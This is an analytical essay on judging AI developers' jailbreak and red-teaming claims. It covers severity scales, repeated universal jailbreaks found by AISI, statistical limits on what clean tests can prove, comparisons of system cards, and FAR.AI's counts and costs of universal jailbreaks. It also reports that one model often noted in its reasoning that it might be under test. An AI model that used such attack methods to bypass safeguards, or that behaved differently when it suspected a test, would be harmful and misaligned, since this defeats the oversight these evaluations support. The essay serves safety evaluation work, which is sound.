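A pass-or-fail rule doesn't distinguish a barely useful attack from a catastrophic one if both pass. In July 2026, after the export controls on its models, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to develop the scale, and lists consistent communication with governments as one of the scale's purposes.

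The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools offer | Expert-level work with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
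| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs time and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and grading stops. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level but cannot lower it. It may raise the level, for example, if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes worse when combined with another, or is a narrow trick that exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software.

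Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the jailbreak would have been serious. If someone did the same today and the model responded identically, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The grade would be CJS-0 even if the technique were public and took no effort.

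In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists the four axes but doesn't give a CJS level for any of Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks. Its statement that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak doesn't rule out one rated high. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could have done the same work unaided, the four sessions that ended in an exploit would all be CJS-0, so a rating can depend heavily on an untested judgement about capability gain. The November card for Fable 5.2 is also worth checking for CJS levels, because outsiders could dispute a level with four axis scores much more specifically than the word "critical" alone.

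When a jailbreak's severity is graded by how much it helps an attacker beyond existing tools, the grade falls if another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In one sense this is correct, because an attacker who can already get the help elsewhere gains little from the jailbreak. But if every developer grades this way, each can cite the others' models, and grades will fall while dangerous help becomes easier to get. Readers could at least see this happening if developers published each grade with the tools used for comparison.

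The discoverability axis is harder to defend as drafted. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A technique that an expert finds in an afternoon and reports privately seems to fit both descriptions. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, so it should lower the score, but not to zero if others are likely to find the same technique soon.

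Adding the scores could also understate how serious a jailbreak is, since one that is devastating on one axis might score almost nothing on the rest and get a low total. Anthropic's power to raise the level is meant to catch such cases, and the rule against lowering it prevents the most obvious abuse. Both still rely on the developer to grade its own failures fairly. With a shared scale, a government tester or a rival company can grade the same jailbreak independently if the developer gives them enough detail.

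## Judging reported fixes and clean results

Before launching GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI worked on fixes for all the jailbreaks its outside testers had reported. AISI, one of those testers, still expected more testing to find similar ones. Both the company and the tester can be right, because a fix may stop one attack but not variants of it. Readers therefore have to judge how much a reported fix covers. When testers found nothing, readers have to judge how much harder someone else might look.

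### AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards and reported what worked, and OpenAI changed the system between rounds. AISI, which had privileged information about the safeguards, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. According to OpenAI, these jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker using one would have lost little of the model's hacking ability.

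A tester's repeated success after repairs matters more than any single jailbreak, which could come from an oversight that the developer only has to correct once. If the tester succeeds after each set of repairs, the system probably has many weaknesses, or one underlying weakness that the repairs haven't fixed.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or the time AISI needed in each. If that time had risen from two hours in the first round to 40 in the last, the repairs would have been making the whole system harder to break. If it had stayed at two hours, they would mostly have been removing individual attacks. The phrase "often within hours" is consistent with both possibilities.

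The card's two repair claims are also worded differently. OpenAI says that all the private firms' findings "were mitigated before launch", but that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" AISI's specific jailbreaks. In the second case, OpenAI doesn't claim that every fix succeeded. It also doesn't report that AISI tried its old jailbreaks on the launched version, though it did commit to further testing with the institute.

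### Fixing one attack or a whole class

Suppose the developer of the no-spoilers model learns that users can get the murderer's name by asking for the murderer's diary. Blocking requests for diaries would stop this attack, but the next user could ask for a letter of confession. A more general fix would be a classifier that checks whether an answer identifies the murderer, whatever form the answer takes. This would stop both the diary and the letter, although it might miss an answer that gives only the murderer's job.

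A developer could describe either repair as "mitigated". The tests it ran afterwards are a better guide to which one it made.

| Test after the fix | In the no-spoilers example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Ask for the same diary again | The fix works on the known attack |
| Variation test | Ask for letters, confessions and interviews | The fix covers close relatives of that attack |
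| New search | Let people look for any way to get the name | These people found other attacks hard to find |

OpenAI ran all three kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. It found no material regressions when it repeated historical jailbreaks, and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. But its searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The fixes and training therefore seem to cover some attacks beyond the exact ones OpenAI already knew, but not every attack its staff could invent.

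"No material regressions" means that Astra did not do noticeably worse than before on the old jailbreaks, but some of them may still work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI adds that the old jailbreaks led to no qualifying exploits, but it makes no similar statement for biology.

The ExploitBench results are still fairly strong evidence for the safeguards, because Astra scored 100% on this benchmark in OpenAI's capability tests, even at the lowest reasoning effort tried. A jailbreak that got past the safeguards without impairing the model would very probably have produced an exploit. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the older vulnerabilities, which would inflate the score as a measure of skill but wouldn't weaken this argument. With a weaker model, the lack of exploits might only have meant that the model couldn't write them.

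The drop from 10% to 0% in the success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 was also a regression result, and AISI's testing rounds showed that other attacks were available.

Automation makes blocking a single jailbreak less useful. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can replace a blocked jailbreak by running the tool again. To slow them down, a developer has to block whatever the generated attacks have in common, or make each search require much more time or computing power.

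Developers don't always make general repairs, partly because these repairs have drawbacks. For example, a classifier that blocks every answer resembling a known attack will also block more legitimate work. A narrow patch can be the right choice on the day someone reports a dangerous jailbreak, as long as the developer then looks for the underlying weakness.

### Counting ChatGPT Agent's findings

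OpenAI's July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, gives more complete counts of findings than the 2026 cards. In the main campaign, 16 experienced red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs attacked an early version of the product. Each chose a rubric describing dangerous biological help and tried to get the highest possible score on it. FAR.AI and AISI tested separately.

| Count | What OpenAI counted |
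|---|---|
| 110 | Submissions that the red teamers considered unsafe |
| 69 | Submissions they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious |
| 16 | Submissions, out of all 179, that exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk |
| 3 | Partial vulnerabilities that FAR.AI found in 40 hours |
| 7 | Universal attacks that AISI found over four rounds |

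OpenAI drew the 16 jailbreaks from all 179 submissions, so "16 jailbreaks in 110 attempts" would be inaccurate. Neither 110 nor 179 is the number of attempts, because one submission could contain several conversations and the red teamers had no reason to submit failed attempts. The 16 make up about 9% of submissions, which is not an attack success rate.

OpenAI says that, for each of the 16 submissions, it either patched the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real weaknesses could be anything up to 16, or possibly more if one submission exposed several.

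FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which got past some layers of defence but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. That warning concerns the design of the whole system, so OpenAI could have patched all three vulnerabilities without addressing it.

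AISI began its work on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. Its seven attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. A jailbreak that works across models is probably exploiting a general weakness, so the quality of the fix is especially important. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with AISI for further testing. When the card came out, readers had OpenAI's claim that the patches worked but no AISI results on the patched system.

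One of OpenAI's own tests gives a hint of how well its repairs carried over. To test the monitor that reviews biology conversations, OpenAI built a difficult set of examples that included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The newer monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in the set. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for the jailbreaks and the borderline cases, so the misses might all have been borderline.

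*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's fixes left it unclear how hard new vulnerabilities were to find. The same problem affects any report that testers found weaknesses and the developer fixed them, because the number of weaknesses found describes the system before the fixes. To judge the repaired system, readers need to know how long testers attacked it after the last fix and what they found.

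The card also reports a clean result from a study of human participants. People without a background in biology took two quizzes about making biological weapons, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one.

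That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Given the published margins of error, the true difference on the first topic could plausibly be between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 15. Later in the card, OpenAI writes that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". A reader could easily take this to mean that the agent gave novices no help.

### GPT-6 Astra's clean result

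Four private firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own red teamers, who had more access, found new jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these would have met the same criteria.

It also leaves out the order of events. If OpenAI had already mitigated the jailbreaks it found before the firms began, the firms were testing a better-protected system. If those jailbreaks still worked during the firms' tests, the firms missed weaknesses that others had found. Their clean result would then be less reassuring, because it would partly reflect the limits of their search.

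Developers could use this kind of comparison to estimate how many jailbreaks remain unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one red team finds 10 jailbreaks and another, working independently, finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's jailbreaks, so its 8 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. The teams have found 14 between them, leaving about 6. Red teams share techniques and tend to find the same easy attacks, so the number left would probably be higher. Even so, outsiders would learn more if developers published the overlap rather than just two separate totals.

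Safeguards can also miss some harmful activity even when outside red teams find no qualifying jailbreak. When OpenAI launched its dots agents, it checked that Astra's safeguards worked equally well in the new product. In the standard configuration, they blocked 85% of high-risk cyber activity in the test. The model itself may have refused some of the remaining 15%.

The card, at least as it stood on October 20, 2026, includes no AISI test of Astra's safeguards. It mentions AISI only for running the simulation in which Astra attacked outside software projects and for testing how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. The list of posts on AISI's blog, the newest dated October 26, also has no title about an Astra safeguard test. That is weak evidence that no such test took place, because the list has no title about AISI's safeguard tests of GPT-5.6, which certainly did.

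AISI may not have tested the safeguards, perhaps for lack of time, since it couldn't complete some of its monitoring tests. Or it may have tested them after the launch, or the results may be in OpenAI's fuller internal report, which is not public. These documents contain no evidence that AISI broke Astra and OpenAI hid it, or that AISI tried to break it and failed.

The lack of an AISI test limits what Astra's clean result can prove. AISI had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, so if the same team had failed to break Astra's, that would have been strong evidence of progress. Tests by four private firms are not an obvious substitute, because AISI still expected to find more problems in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had dealt with everything the private firms found.

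Astra's greater capability is no reason to assume that it is harder to jailbreak. Davies reported that models' scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Astra's new robustness training and its improved scores on jailbreak tests are better reasons for optimism.

### What 1,000 clean hours can rule out

Even a perfectly honest clean result leaves room for undiscovered jailbreaks, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that testers discover jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). To get an upper limit on the rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for *r*:

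*r* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate of findings is about 3 per 1,000 hours (statisticians call this the rule of three). At that rate, 10,000 comparable hours of public attacks on the system would produce 30 findings on average.

| Clean hours of testing | Upper limit per 1,000 hours | Findings at that rate in 10,000 public hours |
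|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower than the upper limit, or even zero. The 95% means that if the rate were 3 per 1,000 hours, only about one test in 20 of this length would come back clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3.

The bottom row shows that a developer would need 30,000 clean hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person, to bring the limit down to one expected finding in 10,000 public hours. Few developers could put that much human effort into every release, which is one reason they use automated attackers.

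The same arithmetic works for published figures. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours of attacking Claude Fable 5.1. That result alone gives an upper limit of about 40 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four firms spent on Astra, so readers can't calculate a limit for their result.

Another example shows the problem without using a rate. Suppose exactly one jailbreak will turn up somewhere in 1,000 hours of testing and 10,000 hours of public use, and it is equally likely to turn up in any hour. The testers have only a 1 in 11 chance of finding it.

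### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that testers and the public have similar skill, access and goals, and attack the same system. It also assumes that each hour of attack is independent and has the same chance of success, and that someone recognises every success and judges it by the same criteria. Real attacks violate most of these assumptions, which can make the rule's upper bound too high or too low.

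An hour of testing with privileged access should count for more than an hour of public use. If each grey-box hour counted as five ordinary hours, 1,000 clean hours would count as 5,000, and the 30 findings would fall to 6. But if five testers spent the 1,000 hours trying variations on the same few ideas, their work might count as only 200 independent hours, and the 30 would rise to 150.

OpenAI's tests of dots show that the upper limit on a failure rate depends on what counts as one independent trial. OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 attack emails and recorded no successful attacks. If each email counts as one trial, the upper limit is 3 / 16,600, or about 0.02% per email. But the emails arrived in 100 simulated inboxes, each containing 166 attacks, and an agent that ignores the first few attacks in an inbox may well ignore the rest for the same reason. If each inbox counts as one trial, the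 upper limit is about 3% per inbox. The emails all came from one automated attacker, so neither figure covers attacks that this attacker wouldn't generate.

Limits calculated from clean testing hours are least reliable against adaptive attackers, because they learn as they work. If a jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours to work out, with almost no chance of success before then, a developer could hire 100 testers for 10 hours each, get 1,000 clean hours, and calculate an upper limit of 3 findings per 1,000 hours. Yet any skilled attacker who kept going for 50 hours would succeed, a rate of 20 per 1,000 hours. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, each of the four people who got through all eight questions needed an estimated 33 hours or more. A thousand similar people who stopped after 10 hours would probably have produced a clean result.

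A red team may divide its hours evenly among several routes of attack, while an attacker can concentrate on the least defended one. Once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the method, so the number of separate findings then matters less than how quickly the developer responds.

Account bans help the developer. In July 2025, OpenAI ran two days of red teamers' ChatGPT Agent traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Members of the public who attacked as openly would lose time opening new accounts, so their hours might be less productive than those in the calculation, though a more careful attacker might not be flagged.

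Given these problems, the figure of 30 is best treated as an illustration of scale. It shows that a clean test and a string of public jailbreaks can both occur without anyone having lied. Readers can't use it to predict how many jailbreaks the public will find in a particular model.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit shows which failure rates a test has ruled out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a system is safe. The ratio compares how probable the result would be under two different assumptions. Kaur, the only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, not at a model developer or a government institute.

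In the main example, a tester gives a system 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. The system is either risky, producing a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, or safer, producing one half as often. The risky system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and the safer one has a 77% chance. Dividing 0.59 by 0.77 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. (That the ratio equals the safer system's chance of passing is a coincidence of halving the rate.) In symbols, with *p* for the risky system's rate of harm, *s* for the safer system's rate and *n* for the number of prompts:

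likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence either way. At 0.77, someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the risky one from 50% to 44%, a very small change for a perfect score on 520 prompts. Even if the alternative were a system that never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, and the estimate would fall only to 37%.

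The same clean result is much stronger evidence about common failures. The table shows Kaur's results as probabilities. Each calculation starts from 50% and compares the risky system with one that fails half as often.

| Risky system's rate of harm | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Chance that the system is the risky one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 21% |
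| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A tenfold change in the odds takes 458 clean prompts when the risky system fails 1 time in 100, but about 4,600 when it fails 1 time in 1,000. A developer limited to 100,000 independent prompts couldn't even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons-related harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

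Kaur describes the derivation as deliberately elementary and treats it as a special case of a bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983 for studies in which the event of interest never happens. It is closely related to the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of about 0.6% for 520 clean prompts. That is too few prompts to show whether the true rate is as low as 0.1%. Kaur adds a way for developers to work out, before running a test, which claims a clean result could support.

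Kaur finds that when the risky system fails 1 time in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure is also evidence for the safer system here, because in 520 prompts the risky system would be expected to fail about five times and the safer one two or three times. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean test could outweigh a known jailbreak. When the risky system fails 1 time in 1,000, a single failure is evidence for the risky system, and stronger evidence than a clean result is for the safer one.

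Neither comparison applies to a jailbreak that someone can reproduce at will. Such a jailbreak proves that the system can give the prohibited help, regardless of how many other prompts produce clean results.

### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

Kaur extends the calculation from fixed prompts to red-teaming campaigns by comparing how likely a campaign is to find a failure if the system is risky with how likely it is to find one if the system is safe. The further apart these probabilities are, the more strongly a clean result suggests that the system is safe. The rates below are made up for illustration, and Kaur did not measure them for any real red team.

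| Test | Chance of a finding if risky | Chance of a finding if safe | Likelihood ratio after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| One campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| One campaign that can't separate them | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.77 |

A clean result from the campaign in the top row would cut the chance that the system is risky from 50% to 10%. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to match this. The campaign in the third row breaks risky systems as often as the one in the top row, but it breaks safe systems equally often, so a clean result from it would leave the chance at 50%. Readers therefore need to know how often a red team breaks safe systems as well as how often it breaks risky ones.

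Developers could learn more than they usually report about how often red teams miss jailbreaks. They could give red teamers an older version of the system with a known jailbreak, without telling them which version it was. If the team missed the jailbreak, its clean result on the new version would mean little. False alarms are harder to measure because nobody has a system known to be safe to test on.

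According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested by December 2025 remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Knowing that AISI broke a system therefore doesn't help readers tell a strong system from a weak one, but knowing how long it took does. AISI's attacks on biological safeguards took ten minutes on one system and seven hours on another, a difference readers would miss if it reported only that both systems had failed.

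More testing also can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaur raises this as a limit on the calculation, since the model may decide once how to act and do the same on every prompt. Thousands of clean answers might then amount to a single observation. Apollo Research faced a similar problem when it tested Astra for deception. It recorded low rates of misbehaviour, but Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Few testers describe their own clean results so plainly, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's conclusion.

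## Comparing one developer's claims with another's

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that red teams from four private firms found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, and Anthropic reported that an outside red team, Trajectory Labs, found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1. The companies disclose different things about how they got these results, so a reader can't use them to decide which model is harder to jailbreak.

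### One outside campaign from each card

The table below uses the five questions to compare those two campaigns with the private firms' July work on GPT-5.6, with separate rows for who the testers were and how long they had. It covers only what the developers published about these campaigns, not the rest of their cards.

| Question | GPT-5.6, private firms | GPT-6 Astra, private firms | Claude Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs |
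|---|---|---|---|
| What did they attack? | Stated: a test copy of the product, with safeguards | Stated: the model with safeguards | Stated: the public version, with safeguards |
| What harm did they try to cause? | Stated: cyber and biological misuse | Partly stated: no breakdown of the clean result by harm | Stated: working exploits for publicly documented flaws |
| Who were they? | Not stated: no names | Not stated: no names | Stated: the company's name |
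| How long did they have? | Partly stated: more than a month, but no hours | Not stated | Stated: about 74 hours and 6,500 requests |
| What counted as success? | Partly stated: more than one prohibited answer, under unpublished grading rules | Partly stated: criteria without cutoffs | Partly stated: severity axes, but no grades |
| What did they find? | Partly stated: OpenAI mitigated every finding but gives no count | Partly stated: nothing that qualified, with no count of near misses | Stated: 11 candidate breaks, with reasons for discounting them |

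Anthropic leads on a count of the cells, but that doesn't show that its models were tested more thoroughly. Trajectory Labs had a narrow task and spent 74 hours on it, about two weeks of full-time work for one person. Readers can see how small the campaign was because Anthropic published the number. The firms that attacked Astra may have worked ten times as long, or half as long.

The companies also report near misses differently. Anthropic reported that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but also that four sessions ended in a working exploit with a weaker model's help. In the format OpenAI used for Astra, Anthropic could have reported only the first finding, in one sentence. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's testers had similar sessions with Astra.

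It is safer to compare one answer at a time than to compare total scores, and to treat "not stated" as unknown rather than bad. Under a total score, Anthropic would gain points for reporting a small campaign, while OpenAI would lose points for leaving out the details of what may have been a large one.

### The November releases

Both companies replaced these models in November. Some of the most useful detail about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, comes from a tester. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the configurations SecureBio attacked and the dates of its access. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 22 days before release, and sent launch-candidate configurations on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later.

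All the configurations had the same underlying model but different biological safeguards. One had the classifiers switched off, so only the model's own refusals remained. Another, called "railfree," had neither classifiers nor trained refusals. Others had the full production safeguards.

This arrangement exposed a problem that a test of the finished product would have missed. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them. The versions with production safeguards refused these requests throughout. The product therefore seems to have relied on one layer of defence for this task, where OpenAI had intended two.

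After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI quickly supplied a version that refused every request on the task. This appears to have fixed the gap, but the perfect score comes from the same benchmark that exposed the problem, so the score doesn't by itself show how the model handles related requests.

SecureBio published its account on December 2, 15 days after the release, so on launch day readers had to rely on OpenAI's own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the first thing to check about any result is which model the testers attacked. In September, OpenAI put the model-only jailbreak results in a separate chapter on robustness. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that jailbreak robustness is now in sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6, within the part on safeguards.

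Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. A result for "the 5.2 model" could therefore come from the public version or from one with looser safeguards.

The headings in the 5.2 card can also be misread. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review puts testing by AISI in section 6.5.7, in the alignment chapter. Safeguards have their own chapter, and prompt injection comes under agentic safety. AISI's name in the list is therefore not enough to show that the institute tried to jailbreak the model in that section.

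### Google and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic each put most of the relevant tests in one long card. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google split this material between a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, as the essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* notes. A reader who opens only the model card may wrongly conclude that Google didn't assess the most severe risks.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is clearer about who did the testing than some longer documents are. Google attributes its internal safety results to automated evaluations, though people may also have run other tests.

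xAI's card for Grok 4.20 names the severe risks it covers, which answers part of the second question. But Grok 4.20 is a different model from Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the two that outside researchers attacked in the summer of 2026, so the card can't confirm or contradict what they found.

### Simula's comparison of cards

Researchers have begun to study the text of system cards without testing the models. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the results.

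The reviewers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic didn't offer to the public. The same was true across the industry, but Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with others and about contamination (cases where a model had seen test material during training).

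Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in Mythos 5's safety beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic reported that, in AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reported that the model was less resistant to prompt injection and handled self-harm risks worse. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

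Comparing developers by their opening summaries can be misleading, because a company can put every bad result in the card and still leave most readers with a better impression than the results support. But Simula could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the numbers, and a developer that never ran the tests would have avoided it.

According to Simula, Anthropic added a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Outside testers who don't know that the version they are attacking has such a safeguard may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the limit of the model's ability. They may also credit the model's training with resistance that the safeguard provides.

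### Tracing 74 claims in GPT-5's card

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, examines which requirements OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet in its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, and how much evidence the card gave for each.

Two researchers marked every claim in the card that the system could or couldn't do something, or that OpenAI had reduced a threat. They then inferred the requirement each claim seemed to support. A third researcher, an expert in safety-critical systems, helped them settle disagreements and merge similar requirements. They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements, though OpenAI had not written any of the 22 as requirements.

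The claims were very unevenly spread. Some of the counts are below, and one claim can support several requirements.

| Requirement inferred from the card | Supporting claims |
|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability | 29 |
| Proper safeguards around the model | 14 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks at least equal to earlier models | 11 |
| Better resistance to prompt injection than earlier models | 9 |
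| Refusal to help with cyberattacks | 6 |
| Support for many languages | 1 |
| Fairness | 1 |

A low count doesn't prove that testing was weak, because one good experiment can be more informative than ten vague assurances. But the reader may still lack basic information. For the fairness requirement, OpenAI named a benchmark and gave the scores but didn't define fairness or say which groups it had in mind.

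OpenAI's claims about jailbreaks supported the requirement that GPT-5 do at least as well as the company's earlier models. Nine of the 22 requirements set a standard relative to previous models. A developer with weak safeguards could meet such a standard at every release and remain far behind its competitors, so readers can't use these claims to tell which company's model is safer.

Khuu and colleagues also drew a diagram of the argument behind the requirement with the most support, which covers chemical and biological capability. Half of the evidence came from a single branch about safeguards. For chemical weapons, the only other support was one threshold assessment, while biology had three more lines of argument. The phrase "biological and chemical" therefore hid how much less evidence there was for chemistry.

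The diagram also shows a problem with the method, since much of the evidence supports a different claim from the one at the top. Good safeguards show only that users may struggle to reach dangerous abilities, not that the model lacks them. The researchers inferred the top claim themselves, and OpenAI might have put it differently. The researchers also list a requirement that GPT-5 "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", which is an odd goal to attribute to a company that tracks self-improvement as a risk.

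Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that another team might pick out different claims, and that one card can't represent the industry. They suggest interviewing the people who write the cards, which would help with the first problem. Any reader can copy the basic exercise by writing down a claim and then listing what the developer offers in support of it.

### FAR.AI's test of four developers' models

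Developers write their own release documents, which limits what comparing those documents can show. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, instead attacked several companies' models with the same methods in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how it did this.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the rest add pressure or context, disguise the text, or follow up on the model's answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500.

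The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain to advance to 24 new ones, and on at least half of those to advance to the domain's full set of 72. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
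|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. Both methods tended to succeed in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more reliably rather than discovered new ones.

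None of the expert's ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model did about as badly as the old one or worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal cybersecurity jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24.

The test conditions differed slightly, although FAR.AI's announcement calls them identical. The researchers screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning setting, and Grok and Gemini at a high one. They also tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and gave it a lower limit on answer length. None of these differences is likely to explain the gap. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting put Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage.

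### What a zero on the leaderboard means

The models with the two zeros may still have given harmful answers. An attack that worked on 60% of biological requests would be very useful to an attacker, but it would fall short of 75% and leave the count at zero.

The 75% bar is also harder to reach than it seems, because the automated graders missed many successful attacks. When the team compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers, the graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders missed that share for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since hundreds of attacks on Grok and Gemini did pass.

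The human check included only one of the four models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other answers in the check came from Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. There is no direct measurement of how often the graders missed harmful answers from Fable 5 or Sol.

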